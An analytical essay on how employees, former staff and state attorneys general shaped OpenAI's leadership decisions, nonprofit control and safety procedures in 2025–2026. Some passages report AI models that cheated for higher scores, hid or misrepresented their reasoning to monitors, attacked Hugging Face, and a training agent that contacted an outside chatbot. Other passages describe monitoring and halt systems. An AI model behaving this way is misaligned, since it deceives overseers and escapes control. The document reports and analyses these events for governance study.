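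In May, staff pressed Lehane at a tense meeting to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the fund. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed a blog post for employees on 1 June. The post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026), says that no outside political group speaks for the company, and that OpenAI has given nothing to any super PAC and does not direct Leading the Future.

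Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the fund had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He said he and his wife had no plans to give more "at this time". He did not announce this publicly, and the press reported it only on 30 September.

In July, seven OpenAI employees said they were giving more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival fund, according to an Inc. article posted by the Center for Political Accountability (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000. The other six gave only about $15,000 between them, so the total is better evidence of his conviction than of a broad revolt. Guardrails Alliance later said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed Brockman's mind.

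This is one of the best-documented cases of researchers changing what a leader of a frontier company did. Brockman called the effect on staff a problem in a private message more than three months before the press found out, so he was not trying to impress the public. But he was writing to the people who were upset, and he had an obvious reason to tell them that their feelings mattered.

The timing also leaves some doubt. Brockman had already missed the March date when staff confronted Lehane in May. He may have been responding to earlier complaints from employees, or lost enthusiasm for the fund for other reasons. He said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of its spending. That month the press also reported that a group linked to the fund was offering influencers money to warn about Chinese AI, which might well give a donor second thoughts even without pressure from colleagues.

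Brockman's decision is a policy concession, but he gave up little power by making it. He kept $25 million, which he can still donate next year. The decision also did not cripple the fund, Leading the Future, which had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and was still well funded in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). By then it had spent about $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, the candidate some OpenAI employees supported. Bores narrowly lost his primary even though groups on his side spent more than twice as much.

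Lovely argues that OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the fund mainly to influence its own staff. Officials in Washington continued to treat the fund as speaking for OpenAI, he writes, but the company gains if its researchers stop feeling responsible for what the fund does. If he is right, the staff had enough leverage to make leaders explain themselves, and the leaders then used the explanation to reduce the pressure. The blog post was still of some use to employees because, as technical researcher Shantanu Jain noted, they could now show it to congressional staff.

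Lovely also believes that OpenAI was fairly open about the Hugging Face attack because hiding it would have turned employees against the company. If so, employees influenced OpenAI without petitioning it. But Hugging Face had detected the break-in itself and reported it to the police before OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests, so OpenAI might have struggled to keep its role secret even if its employees had said nothing.

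### Who moved OpenAI on state bills

OpenAI's staff also say they changed the company's position on regulation. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Employees told the global affairs team they were disappointed. Within weeks, OpenAI dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger Illinois bill, SB 315. It later backed a California bill on independent audits at the last moment, according to Curi.

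An OpenAI spokesperson gave Curi a different explanation, saying that there was a lot of debate inside the company but that "what ultimately drives our policy positions" was how quickly its own technology was advancing. Other people close to the companies told her that executives saw that the public was turning against AI and that some regulation was coming, and preferred to help write it.

Leading the Future has no safety researchers to keep happy, so its behaviour offers a rough test of whether OpenAI changed its position only because of its staff. If so, the fund should not have changed its own. But its sister organisation endorsed SB 315 shortly after OpenAI did, and the fund itself came out in favour of New York's RAISE Act, which Bores had co-written. This suggests that politics was pushing them all in the same direction. However, the fund may have been trying to please Brockman, from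 whom it still hoped for a second gift, and its sister organisation waited until SB 315 had passed, when it had nothing to lose by supporting it.

Better evidence of the researchers' influence comes from a critic close to the Trump administration, who complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington, where officials find the company inconsistent. This person had no reason to flatter the staff, although blaming them is also a convenient way to belittle the company. Employees probably helped end OpenAI's support for the liability shield, since they had objected to that bill in particular and the reversal came quickly. Their influence on the later endorsements is harder to separate from the effect of the political mood.

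An endorsement is a policy concession, because the company can oppose the next bill, and OpenAI worked against audit proposals in other states. But a bill that passes is binding, and no chief executive can repeal it. Staff can therefore obtain something stronger than their employer would ever grant them directly, just by persuading it to stop fighting a bill.

### Pacing the Frontier

The largest petition of 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", sought action from the US government rather than from the companies. It appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed it within about a day. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition stopped any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the government to support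 an international effort to build the tools for slowing progress everywhere, if that became necessary.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces early counts, in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. The number at OpenAI later reached 394, according to Korbak and colleagues. That is almost four times as many as signed the letter on military use. Google had 199 early signatures, compared with nearly 1,000 for the military letter, but the military letter was open to people across Google whose work has nothing to do with frontier models.

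The signatories' names were more striking than their number. Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders signed. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) also lists OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist, and DeepMind's head of safety and alignment among the signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

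The petition probably didn't put pressure on those leaders. Staff who sign alongside their chief executive take no risk, and he learns nothing about whether they would leave. On 4 June, nearly eight weeks before the petition, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, so its employees were supporting company policy. The petition may even have relieved the leaders of some pressure, because nobody can blame a chief executive for carrying on if no company can slow down alone.

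The signatories still had good reasons to address the government. Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause alone, partly because of competition. Geoff Penington, a signatory at OpenAI, pointed out that companies coordinating a slowdown could run into competition law. Only a government could solve either problem. If a government gained the means to slow a company down over its chief executive's objections, that would limit leaders' power far more than any staff campaign has. A leader could sincerely want such a limit, provided it also applied to competitors.

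The petition drew broad support, but its text was weaker as a result. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called it "softpedaling" because it never says that AI might destroy civilisation. Mowshowitz agreed that it understated the danger but thought that a blunter version would have lost signatures. A demand that leaders had to resist, such as publishing how they use their strongest models internally, would presumably have lost even more signatures. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, asked for that kind of transparency when he explained why he had signed, but the petition did not include it.

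The petition probably did show worried researchers at OpenAI that hundreds of colleagues, their own chief scientist and their counterparts at rival companies shared their concern. That makes a later, less comfortable demand easier to organise. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, several senior colleagues publicly supported him.

The table compares what each campaign asked of company leaders with what it obtained.

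| Campaign | Participants | Demand on leaders | Result | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 Google staff | Drop the contract; never build technology for war | Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles | Concession, plus a process commitment that Google later deleted |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Up to 1,100 Google and OpenAI staff | Refuse mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Both companies signed; OpenAI added wording on surveillance | Concession at OpenAI, nothing at Google |
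| Letter to Pichai, April 2026 | Over 600 Google staff | Refuse all classified work | Google signed | Nothing |
| DeepMind union, May 2026 | DeepMind staff in Britain | Ethics body, right to refuse work, no harmful technology | No public sign of any | Nothing so far |
| Brockman's donations, 2026 | OpenAI staff | Separate the company from the super PAC | A public statement; Brockman gave no more | Concession |
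| State bills, 2026 | OpenAI staff | Stop opposing regulation | OpenAI switched to a stronger Illinois bill | Concession |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Over 1,200 staff and executives | None | Endorsements from Anthropic and OpenAI | Nothing required of leaders |

Only the DeepMind union asked for a body that might have been able to overrule management. The others mostly asked leaders to change a decision, and when they succeeded, leaders changed it.

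### Fears about unreleased models

By November 2026 some staff were asking more basic questions, including whether their employers should train new models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies, reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In tests, the models were difficult or impossible to contain. They had learned to cheat for higher scores, and some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

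Staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems had technical solutions. Others wanted the companies to stop training, or to keep future models for internal use. Several said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and others feared that executives would put profit first.

Both companies responded, though neither said it had acted because of its staff. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, which is a process commitment. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. The delay was a single decision, so it would count as a policy concession if staff had pressed for it, but the public evidence doesn't show that they did. Security incidents over the summer had already led both companies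 to pause some of their work, so they had reason to be more careful even without pressure from employees.

These worried employees also want different things. A researcher who wants to stop training and one who wants better monitoring may both threaten to resign, but the chief executive can't satisfy both with one decision. He may reasonably grant whichever demand is easiest for him to meet.

The proposal to keep the best models inside the company could even increase leaders' power. It would protect the public from misuse, and companies could still sell products built on the models' work. But a few people would decide who may use the most capable AI. Forethought feared that a leader could use such control, among other means, to prepare to seize power. Anthropic's spokesperson made a related objection, that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

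Keeping the strongest models in-house would also weaken one of the few checks on OpenAI's leaders. The known power of its Safety and Security Committee is to delay a model's release, and the committee may have no such decision to make about a model that the company never plans to release. Employees who want these models kept in-house would therefore also need to ask for another safeguard, such as giving the committee the power to delay internal use.

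## Former employees and the dispute over OpenAI's nonprofit control

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end that control, and former employees campaigned against it. This case comes closest to testing whether researchers can affect limits on leaders, because the dispute was about whether the nonprofit would keep its power over the chief executive. The nonprofit kept much of that power, but two state attorneys general, who could take OpenAI to court, had also objected to the plan.

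### How the nonprofit controlled OpenAI

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment and put the nonprofit's board in charge of it.

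The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive, as it did in November 2023. Not For Private Gain (2025), a group opposed to the restructuring, described the other safeguards in an open letter. A cap limited investors' profits, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's charter, a statement of its principles, came before their own financial interests. In the charter, OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it.

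Under the December 2024 plan, a new public benefit corporation would have run the business. The nonprofit would have owned shares in it and funded charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science, with no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can influence how OpenAI builds and releases AI because they can enforce the duties of the nonprofit's directors, so they too would have lost most of their influence.

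Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the restructuring to Altman's dismissal and return in 2023. OpenAI itself cited some investors' right to reclaim their money with interest if it did not simplify its capital structure. It also told a court that it struggled to attract and keep skilled people because every significant competitor could offer them conventional shares. OpenAI was therefore using competition for staff as an argument for removing a limit on its leaders.

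### What the former employees argued

Twelve former employees made nearly the opposite argument in April 2025, when they asked to file an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. People outside a case use such briefs to inform the court. Musk accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission, though he also ran a competitor, xAI. According to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025), Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request for them.

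The twelve former employees had held technical and leadership roles. They wrote that the nonprofit structure was a key reason they and many others had joined, according to Neowin's *Former OpenAI employees back Elon Musk's lawsuit over company restructure*. The Decoder reports that they considered the structure essential for attracting people who cared about safety. MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025) highlights their point that ending the nonprofit's control would betray the trust of employees who had joined because of it.

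This is some of the most direct evidence that researchers care who can overrule a chief executive, because the twelve former employees said why they had joined. But they were a small, self-selected group recalling their motives during a dispute. OpenAI could also have been right about its difficulties. A researcher who joined years earlier, when the lab was small, might have valued the nonprofit's control, while a recruit in 2024 might have compared OpenAI's unusual profit shares with a rival's stock.

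The judge refused to accept the brief because she found that it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions she had to decide at that stage. She did not rule on whether the assertions were true.

The letter from Not For Private Gain, dated 17 April, went to the attorneys general instead. It had 37 signatories, including two organisations and ten people who had worked at OpenAI, though Goldman (2025) counted nine former employees. Among the signatories were Daniel Kokotajlo, Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and Nathan Calvin, whom OpenAI later subpoenaed. Before OpenAI released its former staff from its old exit terms in 2024, anyone who had accepted those terms would have risked a lot by signing such a letter.

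The signatories argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, because its purpose was to make AGI go well and it could do more for that purpose by controlling a leading AI company than by giving away money. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes. They also pointed out that OpenAI had not explained why simplifying its capital structure required ending the nonprofit's control.

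They asked the attorneys general to stop the plan and demand answers from OpenAI. They wanted OpenAI to put its mission before both profit and the race to build AGI, and wanted officials to be able to enforce that duty. They also asked for a board with its own staff and budget, enough expertise to recognise a problem, and prompt information from management.

### The reversal and the settlement

On 5 May 2025, eighteen days after the date of the letter, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. Ten days later, in a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said it had adapted its structure in the face of intense competition from companies focused on private gain.

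Not For Private Gain (2025) told the attorneys general that the new plan might be a step in the right direction, but that OpenAI had published too few details to judge. The details mattered because a nonprofit can "control" a company merely by owning a special share that it never uses. It took five more months of negotiation to settle what "control" would mean at OpenAI.

The two states allowed the restructuring in October 2025 in return for 20 concessions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the nonprofit's board the sole power to appoint the new corporation's directors, and the power to remove them. The nonprofit holds these powers through a special class of stock, which only its own board can decide to give up. The corporation also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or, with narrow exceptions, issue new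 shares that carry the right to vote for directors.

The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit. It can require the company to reduce a risk, or halt a model's release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the nonprofit and the corporation must give the committee an "effective approval right" over matters of safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the corporation, but he may attend its board meetings and must receive the safety information its directors get. On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

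The nonprofit still lost a good deal. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the new structure with both the old one and the December 2024 plan. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit could overrule management on anything, and the mission came first in every decision. Now the nonprofit can overrule management, and the mission must come first, only on safety and security issues, which exclude lobbying, for example. OpenAI also dropped the profit caps and its commitment that the nonprofit would govern AGI. In exchange, the nonprofit received 26% of the corporation, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That right gives the nonprofit a financial reason to favour speed, which could influence its safety committee.

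### Who can enforce the terms

| Term | Who can use or enforce it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointing and removing the corporation's directors | The nonprofit's board; the attorneys general, if the board betrays the mission | Nearly all the directors sat on both boards at the start |
| Requiring safeguards or halting a release | The safety committee; the attorneys general, if it neglects its duty | An unpublished document sets out the committee's powers |
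| Considering only the mission on safety and security | The nonprofit, by removing directors; the attorneys general, under their agreements | The company may dispute what counts as a safety decision |
| Approving a sale, a new mission or new voting shares | The nonprofit's board | The board may simply approve |
| 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to weaken its control | The attorneys general | They can object or sue, but have no automatic veto |
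| Annual public reports and regular meetings with officials | The attorneys general | OpenAI supplies most of the information |

California can enforce its agreement in the San Francisco Superior Court, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. Employees are not parties to it, so a researcher who thinks the committee has ignored a dangerous model cannot enforce the terms herself, though she can tell the attorney general.

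The overlap between the boards is the most serious weakness. If Altman pushed ahead with something reckless and the corporation's directors let him, the nonprofit's board could replace those directors. But in November 2025 it consisted of the same people plus Kolter, so they would have had to remove themselves. Robert Weissman, a critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. He was right to doubt that directors would use a power against themselves, but "illusory" goes too far, since the committee can act without the rest of the board.

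The attorneys general partly anticipated this problem. They required OpenAI to have, within a year, a second director who, like Kolter, served only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and former Anthropic trustee, joined that board a month before the deadline. He has the technical expertise that Not For Private Gain called for in a new director. If he serves only on the nonprofit's board, he meets the requirement, and a safety-minded researcher will have gained formal power over OpenAI's leaders through a seat that regulators insisted on.

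The arrangement does limit OpenAI's leaders, much more than the December 2024 plan would have. It is weaker than the one it replaced, except that the states now have specific terms to enforce and their officials meet regularly with the company.

### Who deserves the credit

OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control after former employees had asked for this, so they may have influenced the decision, but others had asked first. Musk sued in 2024, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review that October, six months before the former employees' brief. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office had been investigating for a year and a half.

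The attorneys general also had leverage. A lawsuit from either could have delayed the restructuring, and a delay would have been expensive because investors could ask for their money back. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits OpenAI's change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI had also named their offices as a reason, so the claim doesn't rest only on elected officials, who have an interest in taking credit.

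Investors mostly pushed for fewer constraints on OpenAI, but they did not need everything the company had proposed. They got the profit caps removed and could hold ordinary shares, even though the nonprofit kept control. The signatories had therefore been right to question whether ending that control was necessary.

OpenAI's leaders may also have seen advantages in keeping the nonprofit in charge. In February 2025, two months before the letter, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. A nonprofit that appoints the whole board protects the chief executive from outside shareholders if the directors are friendly to management. Altman may have accepted nonprofit control partly because it restricted Musk and Microsoft more than it restricted him.

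The former employees probably made a real but secondary contribution. They could explain to officials what OpenAI had promised its staff, and they argued clearly that the nonprofit should not sell control at any price. A lawyer in Jennings's office later called the charter "one of the key concessions", and in their letter the former employees had pressed for OpenAI to keep a promise in it. But the attorneys general did not adopt all of the letter's proposals. They allowed the profit caps to be removed and accepted that AGI would not belong to the nonprofit. Internal records from April 2025 might show which arguments officials took from the letter and which they already had.

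Musk's lawsuit helped the campaign by making public some of the founders' early emails. In one from 2015, Altman proposed that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world. The former employees and their allies quoted this email to the attorneys general.

None of this was pressure through the labour market, because the people who signed had already left OpenAI, several of them years earlier. They acted as witnesses and advocates, which required knowledge of the company but did not depend on their being hard to replace. Their warning that OpenAI would betray the people it had recruited might have worried the company if it expected current staff to agree. But there were no public reports of current employees threatening to leave if the nonprofit lost control, and many of them stood to gain from conventional shares. If competition for staff influenced the dispute, it probably strengthened the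 case for weakening the nonprofit.

### The trial and the public offering

A jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). OpenAI could not have known the outcome a year earlier, so the case may still have added to the pressure on it. The verdict also shows how little the former employees could have relied on the lawsuit. The terms that protect the nonprofit's control come from the attorneys general and still stand despite Musk's loss.

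OpenAI has since been preparing to sell shares to the public. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* reports that in May 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinise OpenAI's filings so that investors could see any conflicts of interest or dealings between the company and its executives. Better disclosure would help outsiders judge how independent OpenAI's directors are, but it would not change who appoints them.

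The nonprofit has the sole right to appoint directors. New shareholders could elect them only if the nonprofit agreed, and the attorneys general would get three weeks' notice before it gave up that right. But shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit holds 26%, removing a director against its wishes would take the votes of about 90% of the other shares. If new stock cut the nonprofit's holding to 15%, it would take 78%.

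The nonprofit would still choose the replacement, so shareholders could not install their own candidate. But they could put pressure on a director who had cost them money by supporting a delayed release. A share offering could therefore weaken the nonprofit's control somewhat, even if OpenAI did not change the formal terms.

### Safety reviews and halt orders

OpenAI's newest safety procedures describe how the company should handle a dangerous model in much more detail than the 2025 settlement does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers research, internal use and public release. An article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI tightened its requirements after its models attacked Hugging Face in July,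 so the attack explains the new rules better than any staff campaign does.

An internal Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, may check decisions at each stage, and the nonprofit's committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company's leadership approve or reject the group's recommendations. Unless OpenAI has changed that rule, Altman and his colleagues could move a model into internal use against the group's advice, and only the committee could then stop them.

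OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and describes the framework for them as unfinished. Three days after publishing the paper, OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its work on safety cases. Whatever the reason, management chooses the people who write safety cases and can replace them.

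OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, even if the researcher who wrote the program didn't include a way to stop it. This takes discretion away from individual researchers, but an executive can still decide to let a job continue.

Deciding to stop a job can also take much longer than stopping it. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company did not stop the job for two and a half hours. A faster switch would have shortened only the part of that delay after someone had decided to use it.

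These are commitments to follow processes that are mostly run by the leaders they might restrain. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August OpenAI described its original framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. That was probably sensible, but leaders who can replace their own rules could also do so for bad reasons.

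The law makes some of the promises harder to ignore, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its duties under California and EU law. It covers models OpenAI has released and, for some risks, models it uses internally. OpenAI can revise the framework, but its leaders cannot freely disregard the version in force.

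The nonprofit's committee could make the rest of the procedures a stronger check. If a safety review found that a model hides its reasoning and Altman wanted staff to start using it anyway, the committee's power over releases would not apply. But the California agreement also lets the committee oversee how OpenAI develops models and require measures to reduce risk, which might cover internal use or even training. Whether it does may depend on the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the resolution, and there is no public sign that it has.
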